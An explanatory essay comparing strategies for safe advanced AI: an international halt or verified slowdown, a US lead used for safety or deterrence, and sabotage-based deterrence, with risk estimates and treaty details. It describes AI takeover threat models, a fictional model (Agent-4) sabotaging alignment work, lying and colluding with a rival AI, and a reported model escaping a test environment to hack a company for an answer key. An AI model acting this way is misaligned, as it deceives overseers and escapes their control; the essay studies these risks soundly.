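# Theories of victory for advanced AI: treaty, US lead, or careful companies

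## What a theory of victory is and how to compare them

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Many people who study superintelligence, including some who work at those companies, think it could lead to human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Proposals for reducing the danger include export controls on chips, safety tests, and treaties. A theory of victory describes a safe end state for advanced AI and a plausible strategy for reaching it with measures like these.

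The phrase "theory of victory" comes from military planning. Katzke and Bullock, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argued for having one in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024). They complained that people in the field mostly name outcomes to avoid, such as misuse or loss of control, and that a measure against one danger can accidentally undermine a measure against another. Two years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander complained more bluntly that people who want to regulate a little more, or a little less, mostly can't picture what AI going well would look like.

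Convergence Analysis requires a theory's end state to keep the risk of existential catastrophe negligible for a very long time and to leave humanity free to change course later. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow, and actionable, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The whole theory should also be robust, meaning that it works whether AI advances quickly or slowly and whether safety turns out to be easy or hard. A robust theory is probably a set of conditionals, with one strategy for slow progress and another for fast progress.

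Katzke and Bullock discuss three candidates without choosing between them. Under a moratorium, countries agree to bar AI development beyond some threshold and enforce the ban by controlling chips. Under an "AI leviathan", one well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, polices everyone else. Under "defensive acceleration", governments and developers speed up protective technologies so that defence stays ahead of attack. The moratorium and the leviathan both have precedents from the 1940s, when Albert Einstein called for a world government to control the atomic bomb and Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its brief monopoly on the bomb to force other countries to disarm.

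As of 2026, the proposals under active discussion are of three types: an international agreement to halt or slow development, a US lead used either to slow down or to deter rivals, and careful companies with improving safeguards.

### The basic concepts

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. To make them, companies need enormous amounts of compute, which is the chips and computing time used to train and run AI. Almost every plan involves compute because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. They are harder to hide than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick.

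Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned systems end up in control and humans cannot regain control.

Much of the argument is about how long developers could pause to make new systems safe during an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. That depends on lead time, which is how long the front-runner could slow down before a rival caught up. A company three months ahead of its nearest competitor could spend three months on safety before it lost first place.

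The proposals differ in how they create that time. A halt is an enforced stop to making frontier models more capable. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) describes halts that would end once alignment research had advanced far enough, or once someone had built working lie detectors. A verified slowdown is an agreement to limit how fast capability grows, with each side able to check the other. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, which would stretch development that might otherwise take a single year over a decade or so. Pacing means that companies or a government limit how fast capability grows without halting it, for example by requiring a waiting period before a stronger new model may help build its successor. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states try to deter rivals from seeking dominant AI by threatening to sabotage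 any attempt.

### What victory has to cover

A low but steady risk is not victory, because it accumulates. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* shows that with a constant annual risk r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is 1 − (1 − r)^T, so a risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century. Convergence Analysis proposes a standard of an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. Even an expected time of 1,000 years, or a risk of 0.1% a year, means a risk of nearly 10% per century. Such a state might be acceptable while people work out something better, but it would be a poor permanent outcome.

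Definitions of victory also differ in which catastrophes they count. The narrowest requires only that misaligned AI never takes over, and treats everything else as ordinary politics. Most people who have drawn up lists of plans think this is too narrow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, rate nine strategies by their effect on takeover, war and the concentration of power in a small group.

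The concentration of power matters because alignment alone does not prevent it and may make it easier. An AI system that reliably does what its owners intend lets them use everything it can do. *AI 2040*, a policy scenario published in July 2026 by the American forecasting team AI Futures Project, argues that if the companies align their systems, a tiny group, possibly one person, would for some months control the world's only army of superintelligences. Some of that group's options would amount to taking over the world.

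The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have made this worry central to their work. MacAskill thinks any single actor probably has mistaken moral views, that the people who gain absolute power are worse than people chosen at random, and that once in power they stop hearing the disagreement that might correct them. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he conceded that the opposite view is not insane, since one powerful guardian might look like the safest option if many different actors could each cause a catastrophe. Forethought's alternative to utopia is "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards something good. This is close to the requirement that an end state leave options open, but it adds a requirement about who gets to choose among them.

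Humans could also lose influence without a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could gradually remove that need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, similarly argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a government has less reason to care about citizens whose work it no longer needs. This could happen even if every AI system did as its owner asked, so a plan that aims only to prevent takeover would not address it.

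An earlier form of this dispute concerned the "pivotal act". Eliezer Yudkowsky and others around MIRI argued that the first project with a powerful, aligned AI should use it for a single action that ends the danger, such as disabling the hardware that anyone else would need. Andrew Critch replied in 2022 that a project that plans this gives everyone else reason to distrust it and race against it. He proposed instead a "pivotal process", in which many actors share the work of making the world safe.

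### Three senses of "most plausible"

People who call a plan plausible may mean that someone is likely to try it, that it is likely to work if someone does, or that it is worth working toward now. Proponents of different plans often misunderstand each other because they use the word in different senses.

The chance that governments or companies will try a plan depends on politics and incentives. *AI 2040* recommends a verified slowdown, which it calls Plan A, but its authors do not expect it to happen. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that five of them put the chance between 3% and 15%, while 80,000 Hours gives 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". All five consider a race at nearly full speed the most likely path.

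Whether a plan would work once tried depends a good deal on how many things must all go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* identifies eight conditions that Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends on, and the plan fails if any of them fails. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the plan would succeed 43% of the time (0.9^8). Fallbacks improve the odds. Three independent ways of catching the same fault, each with a 50% chance of success, would together catch it 87.5% of the time. So a plan with fewer steps, or with fallbacks for the hard ones, can be more likely to succeed than one whose individual steps all look better.

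To find a proposal's weak steps, the AI Futures Project recommends a test it calls scenario scrutiny. The planner tries to write a detailed, believable story in which the proposal succeeds, and notes where it stops being believable. The group thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test. Passing is only weak evidence that a proposal would work, though, since a good writer can make an unlikely chain of events seem plausible.

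Whether a plan is worth working for depends on what extra effort would change. Effort can make a good plan more likely to happen or a likely plan less dangerous. *AI 2040* applies this standard when it calls its long-shot plan "plausible enough to aim for".

### A worked comparison

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt orders the options by lead time. The first is strong international cooperation, which provides about ten years. Next is a US government effort that secures one to three years, followed by a leading company that uses its own lead of two to nine months. In the fourth, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support, and in the last there is almost no effort. Greenblatt estimates takeover risk at 7% with the ten-year agreement, rising to 75% with almost no effort. These estimates are one researcher's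 judgements and cover only takeover.

A range like that shows which plan is safest, but how much each plan adds to the total risk also depends on how likely it is to happen. The total risk is the sum, over all plans, of each plan's probability multiplied by the takeover risk under it. *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, gives both kinds of figures. Hamamoto reports the range of probabilities across five authors and the median estimates of takeover risk by one of them, Eli Lifland, for plans that begin in early 2029. In the table, each plan's weight is the midpoint of its probability range, rescaled so that the five weights add up to 100%. The rescaling leaves out a halt and other paths because they have no comparable figures.

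| Plan | Authors' odds | Weight | Takeover risk | Points of total risk | Points of takeover avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown | 3–15% | 10% | 28% | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Sabotage of China's programme, lead spent on safety | 8–15% | 13% | 50% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Domestic regulation | 8–25% | 18% | 55% | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| Leading company spends some of its lead | 10–20% | 17% | 60% | 10.1 | 6.7 |
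| Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 42% | 75% | 31.4 | 10.5 |

The total risk of takeover is about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of avoiding it. A verified slowdown is by far the safest plan, but it contributes only 7 of those 39 percentage points. The race contributes more than 10, even though it fails three times out of four, because it is four times as likely to happen as a verified slowdown. If a verified slowdown became twice as likely, and the race became less likely by the same number of percentage points, the total risk would fall to about 56%.

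These figures are rough, and the midpoints are nobody's actual opinion. Lifland reports very little confidence in the exact estimates, but more in the conclusion that a verified slowdown beats sabotage, a company-led slowdown and a race. The total depends most on the race row. Greenblatt gives a 55% chance of avoiding takeover in a race and Kokotajlo gives 10%; replacing Lifland's 25% with their figures moves the total to 48% or 67%. For the verified slowdown, individual authors' estimates of takeover risk range from 19% to 30%, well above the 7% that Greenblatt gave in 2025 for ten years of international cooperation, though the two plans differ in detail.

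The comparison changes somewhat if victory means more than avoiding takeover. Lifland also estimated the chance of a "great future" at 42% under a verified slowdown and 10% under a race. With the same weights, the overall chance is only about 20%, and the verified slowdown now contributes as much to it as the race does. By these estimates, a world that avoids takeover still has a large chance of a disappointing future.

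The same figures help in deciding what to work on. Moving one percentage point of probability from the race to the verified slowdown lowers the total risk by 0.47 points. Research that cuts the takeover risk within a race by one point lowers the total by 0.42 points, while the same cut within a verified slowdown lowers it by only 0.10. A treaty campaigner and a safety researcher at a racing company could therefore accept the same table and disagree only about which one-point change would take less effort to achieve.

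Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of their nine strategies, so the case for it hardly depends on which one is chosen. The value of widening the US lead over China depends more on the strategy, and looks lower under those that try to preserve an international balance of power. Even under those strategies, it is unclear whether a wider lead would help or hurt. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that China would gain from an enforced tie if it were losing the race, so an American lead may be part of what persuades Beijing to negotiate.

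## An international agreement to halt or slow development

A country that slows down alone gives up its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody made other countries stop, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A longer delay would require an agreement that covers the whole world and allows each side to check on the others.

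Two groups have each worked out such an agreement in detail. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, wants a halt that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown of about ten years, during which AI keeps improving under supervision.

### MIRI's proposal for a halt

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft moratorium. Scher and colleagues add numerical detail and describe the institutions that would run the agreement. Under their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition through a two-member council in which each has a veto. A technical body coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Members refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, which gives other countries a reason to join.

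Training a model takes a vast amount of arithmetic to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. The draft would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24, so companies were already exceeding the limit when MIRI wrote the draft. A developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running their existing models, including those behind ChatGPT, but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

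Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared site. The owner of a smaller, undeclared cluster could exceed the lower training limit without anyone noticing, but the cluster would be too slow for a banned run to be practical. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24.

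Inspectors at declared sites would check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. With 2025 methods, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one, so slow cables between them would prevent most training. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

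The limits on research are the most contentious part of the draft. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, in five years a training run at the 10^24-operation limit would produce a model that now takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations (3^5 = 243 times as many). The draft therefore bans research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training across scattered clusters, and more efficient AI chips. It does not restrict applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the ban is enforceable, because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total. Inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers could claim asylum.

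Enforcement starts with sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a project heading for superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, which is a lot to ask of nuclear powers. Both council members, China and the United States, must consent to an inspection of a suspicious site, so either could block one on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its spies and the threat of force.

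The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems reliably for several years and experts agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. This could take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but do not want to count on five years being enough.

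MIRI prefers a halt because it thinks the alternatives let someone build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. In its May 2025 research agenda, MIRI compared four futures. In one, governments regulate lightly, as they do today. In another, a US national project races to control AI development everywhere. In a third, states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. In the fourth, countries build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop AI development, and then use it. MIRI judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but the fourth.

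Scher and colleagues do not expect AI to make the other plans work by doing the alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to do it and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. They also hold that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. The case for a halt is much weaker if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and they offer only general reasons for thinking it hard. They respond that uncertainty about how hard it is gives governments a reason to prepare for a long halt, which they could always end early.

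### AI 2040's proposal for a slowdown

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, when an intelligence explosion is close. They declare where their chips are and stop all new training, though companies keep serving customers. Training later resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. If this work succeeds, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030; otherwise, the stop can continue indefinitely.

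Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator. Companies must publish their training methods and the activity of their research data centres, so everyone can see what the others are doing. The AI Futures Project expects this openness to let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that no company gains overwhelming power. Model weights stay secret because terrorists could remove the safeguards from a published model.

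The scenario is a slowdown only compared with an intelligence explosion. According to 80,000 Hours, its economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a dividend from AI's profits supports everyone.

The plan's most unusual feature is that each country builds its new data centres within easy reach of its rival's forces, in case the deal collapses. China builds in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal does collapse, each country moves to seize the rival's data centres near its border, and the owner destroys them first. Kokotajlo also suggests kill switches that the rival controls. With either method, both sides lose the chips they have added since signing, and neither has to bomb the other's territory.

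### How each agreement could fail

The AI Futures Project's main objection to a long halt is that treaties do not last. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lapsed after a few decades. If a halt collapsed before anyone had solved alignment, the race would resume, possibly in a more hostile world.

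Cheating also becomes more dangerous with time. Alexander assumes that a country hides 1.5% of its chips, and reports an estimate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A slowdown lasting until 2040 would end at about that point. A thirty-year halt would be exposed to this risk for much longer, unless it also stopped the progress in chips and algorithms that makes small projects more powerful each year. MIRI's research ban is meant to do this, but Alexander thinks stopping it entirely could require authoritarian measures.

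Plan A has the opposite problem, because a secret project can copy published research. Some critics fear that researchers will publish an algorithm so efficient that someone could build dangerous AI on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project replies that companies have less reason to look for such algorithms if they cannot keep them secret, and that some improvements work only at large scale. It also relies on the open projects staying well ahead of any secret one. Under a halt, no open project is advancing, so a secret project with 100,000 chips might give a country real power.

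Under Plan A, compute piles up while the deal lasts, so if the deal fails, the intelligence explosion could be faster than it would have been without one. Tom Davidson of Forethought has compared this problem to dry tinder. Kokotajlo accepts the premise and says that a resumed race might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute. His answer is to destroy the new data centres. Thomas Larsen, who is named first on *AI 2040*, concedes that building the data centres makes sense only if the destruction and the monitoring are both reliable, and if scaling up quickly brings large benefits.

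The data centres might not be destroyed. By the mid-2030s they would be doing much of the economy's work, and a government might not dare to lose them. Even if every new data centre were destroyed, published algorithms and some copies of expert-level models would survive, so a collapse of the agreement in 2036 would leave the world closer to superintelligence than it was in 2029.

If a halt failed, AI development would restart more slowly if there were fewer chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a moratorium on making new AI chips, which rivals could verify easily because chip factories are so large and expensive. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries also scrapped their existing chips and factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they want people to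 keep the benefits of existing AI.

The deeper disagreement is about whether expert-level AI would make alignment easier. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but he thinks a billion honest AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, might do it in a few years. MIRI considers a plan like that an irresponsible gamble. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, above the 10% that MIRI calls unacceptable. The AI Futures Project grants that a halt is the better choice for anyone who both expects the deal to last and doubts that more capable AI would help with safety. Governments would not have to settle this first, because both plans begin by counting chips and stopping training.

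### Related proposals

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, calls for a treaty to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, with licences for large training runs and a ban on AI that improves itself. PauseAI, a protest movement, concentrates on building the political will that the other plans need, organising demonstrations and lobbying legislators in the hope that governments will negotiate a pause. Others would replace the race with a single international project. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023, and Miles Brundage has proposed a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Scher and colleagues object that an international body would not know how to align superintelligence either, though they would accept a monitored global project after a halt. A single project would also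 concentrate power, which Plan A is meant to avoid by keeping many companies in the field.

### What inspectors could detect

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' sales records.

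A secret project's strength depends on how many chips it has, whatever their share of the total. If a country had ten million AI chips, 1.5% would still be 150,000, more than the 10,000 to 100,000 that Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* are needed to train a frontier model. The case for Plan A therefore depends less on finding every chip than on the forecast that a secret project would progress slowly.

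Checking what the known chips are doing is harder. Barnett and colleagues graded the available tools in 2025 and found that governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres and confirm that a chip factory had shut down, but that chips that securely report their own location or use were far from ready. Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that could withstand a competent state to take two to five years to develop. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one to two years. Until such tools exist, inspectors would have to stay on site, or owners would have to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Inspection on this scale has some precedent in START, under which American and Soviet or Russian inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years.

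Nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted a model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, so once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. This is why MIRI wants development to stop before anyone trains such a model.

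### Whether the chance is closing

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to stop AI development even if they later want to. Chips are spreading to more countries, partly through smuggling, and companies keep publishing ways to train models across distant clusters. Algorithmic progress is the hardest trend to reverse. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall below MIRI's 10^22 monitoring limit in a little over eight years at the slowest rate, or just over two at the fastest.

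MIRI's draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave running, which Scher and colleagues based on the AI of August 2025. Since then, an OpenAI model has used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack the AI company Hugging Face in search of an answer key. If current models can already do serious harm or speed up AI research, a halt on training would also need controls on their use, which would make it more intrusive and expensive.

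Barnett sees no way to tell in advance when it will be too late, and so recommends measures that keep the option open. Governments could register existing chips and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. They could also limit the spread of chip-making equipment and pay for research on monitoring. These steps cost far less than a halt, and a verified slowdown would need most of them too.

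Plan A's schedule, with a deal in 2029, leaves little time. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research before then, by the end of 2028. A government that waited for a crisis before developing the monitoring equipment might have to keep its chips switched off for a year or two.

### Whether governments would sign

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not exist. Still, experts are worried enough that a halt is conceivable. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Because the signatories were self-selected,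 their number is weak evidence of what most voters would accept, and even weaker evidence that voters would support research bans and air strikes. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The name overstates the dialogue's content. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and according to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese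 government's text still calls the talks an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Neither commitment limits training or lets anyone inspect a data centre. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying that the meeting produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI as it is. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. The dialogue could become the first stage of MIRI's plan, which starts with confidence-building and transparency. Exchanging information about the locations of data centres and the capabilities of unreleased models, as Barnett recommends, would be a clearer sign of progress.

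China's public position is compatible with a deal. At the summit Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports official support for further talks. These statements do not commit China to a ceiling on capability or to foreign inspectors.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that this would slow China too, since Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. Chinese companies might still catch up in six months, as MIRI expects, but they would find it harder to go further without new American work to build on.

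## A US lead used to slow down or to deter rivals

An agreement needs China's consent before anyone slows down. Other strategists want the United States to act first and negotiate later, if at all. Some would build up a lead over China and use part of that time for safety work. Others expect neither country to get far ahead, because each could sabotage the other.

### Winning first and settling afterwards

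The best-known plan of this kind is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade's progress in a year and reach superintelligence soon afterwards.

The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that whoever built superintelligence first would have a decisive military advantage. It compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 soldiers. It argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and might even let the leader disable an opponent's nuclear weapons.

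Aschenbrenner does not think a startup could protect such a technology from spies, or that a chief executive should command it. In *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might stay formally private, as defence contractors such as Boeing do.

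This plan depends on tight security, because a rival that stole an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and could go faster by taking less care. If the United States keeps its secrets, it can use some of its lead to make the technology safer. Aschenbrenner suggests delaying for perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or moving a large share of compute to alignment research. He wants a lead of about two years, and expects that the United States would race without slowing if it had only two months.

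Once an American victory is certain, the United States offers China a settlement. It promises not to interfere in China's affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China accepts safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner calls a treaty before that point "fanciful", because a country that cheated and gained a lead of a few months might win everything.

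The nuclear precedent for this settlement is mixed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same account holds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. Aschenbrenner takes the nonproliferation regime as his model, but this history supports a settlement between equals better than one offered by a winner. He could answer that the Soviet Union expected to build its own bomb, whereas China would know it had lost the race.

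Beijing would also have to believe the American promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a country that would suffer for breaking a promise today might suffer little once it has superintelligence, and that a later president might have different aims. They suggest combining public commitments with legal limits on the use of military AI, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that models follow. They find credible promises hardest to make when everyone is certain that the United States alone will have powerful AI, which is when Aschenbrenner would make his offer.

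### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner's technical and economic forecasts have done well. In *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Prajan (2026) quotes the *New Yorker* writer Stephen Witt, who confirms that spending on AI infrastructure now rivals the US defence budget and that AI outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Aschenbrenner has also made a lot of money from these forecasts through a hedge fund named after the essay, although the fund lost about $35 billion in July 2026.

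Aschenbrenner also warned that, without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. This is consistent with his warning but does not show which secrets China obtained.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts look weaker. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that Washington has loosened export controls and approved commercial deals where Aschenbrenner expected a security clampdown. His deadline for a government project has not yet passed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) says his clearest error was forecasting that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. This matters for his plan because locking down the American labs protects less of the lead if strong models are freely available.

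### AI 2027's slowdown ending

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story with two endings. In one, the leader uses its lead to work on safety. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when researchers find circumstantial evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment work. In October 2027 a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

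OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who ask isolated copies the same questions and get contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but its overseers can read its plans. By December DeepCent has caught up, so the two-month lead has given OpenBrain about two months for safety work.

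OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because it has far more chips. The president has used emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which now has half the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent. American cyberattacks later slow China's research by 40%. In January 2028 OpenBrain's researchers find a training method that gives a new model the intended goals, and each aligned model then helps check its successor. Superintelligence arrives in April. Some members of the safety team beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind.

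Many things have to go right. The company must catch Agent-4 while it can still shut it down, and the committee must act on incomplete evidence. The researchers then have about three months to solve alignment well enough to trust the results. China must not respond to the cyberattacks with war. In the story, China's own AI is misaligned and secretly makes a deal with the American one, which helps produce a peace treaty. Finally, the 10 to 20 executives and officials who control the American AI must not use it to seize power.

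Kokotajlo and colleagues call *AI 2027* a forecast, "not a recommendation or exhortation". They wrote the race ending first, then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They do not endorse many of the choices in this second ending, and *AI 202X* quotes them admitting that its technical assumptions are optimistic. The assumption that OpenBrain has a large lead over other American companies has also held up poorly. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several American companies were close together at the start of 2026, and imagines two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. In that scenario, OpenBrain could not slow down for even two months without losing its domestic lead, unless the government restrained its rivals.

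### How long the US lead is

The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. MIRI's figure is similar, at 6 months. A six-month delay like the one Aschenbrenner suggests would take up most or all of a lead of that size. These estimates rely mainly on released models, so the gap between the best internal systems could be larger or smaller.

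The lead could grow during an intelligence explosion, as it does in *AI 2027*, because the country with more chips can run more automated researchers. But both chips and ideas leak to rivals. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that smuggling and gaps in export controls may have let vast quantities of advanced American AI technology reach China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most advances in one country soon spread to the other, by publication or theft.

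Better security might not fix this. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even a lab as secretive as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. Ord therefore rejects plans that put off safety research until powerful AI is nearly ready.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long". The AI Futures Project therefore treats using the lead as a fallback, which it calls Plan B. The United States would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed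 determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Aschenbrenner would get ahead first and negotiate from strength, whereas Plan B starts with negotiation and gives up some of the lead to make it credible. Plan B also depends on good intelligence about China's progress. A government that underestimated that progress would lose its lead, and one that overestimated it would waste time it could have spent on safety. Lifland considers takeover much more likely under Plan B than under a verified slowdown, even if Plan B goes roughly as intended.

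### Deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes as one country pulls ahead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) on those incentives. They oppose an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence because they think China would notice it in time to stop it.

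Their strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments guard uranium. Competitiveness means making more chips in the United States, which depends heavily on Taiwan for them, and adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces. Mutual assured AI malfunction is meant to stop either superpower from seeking dominance.

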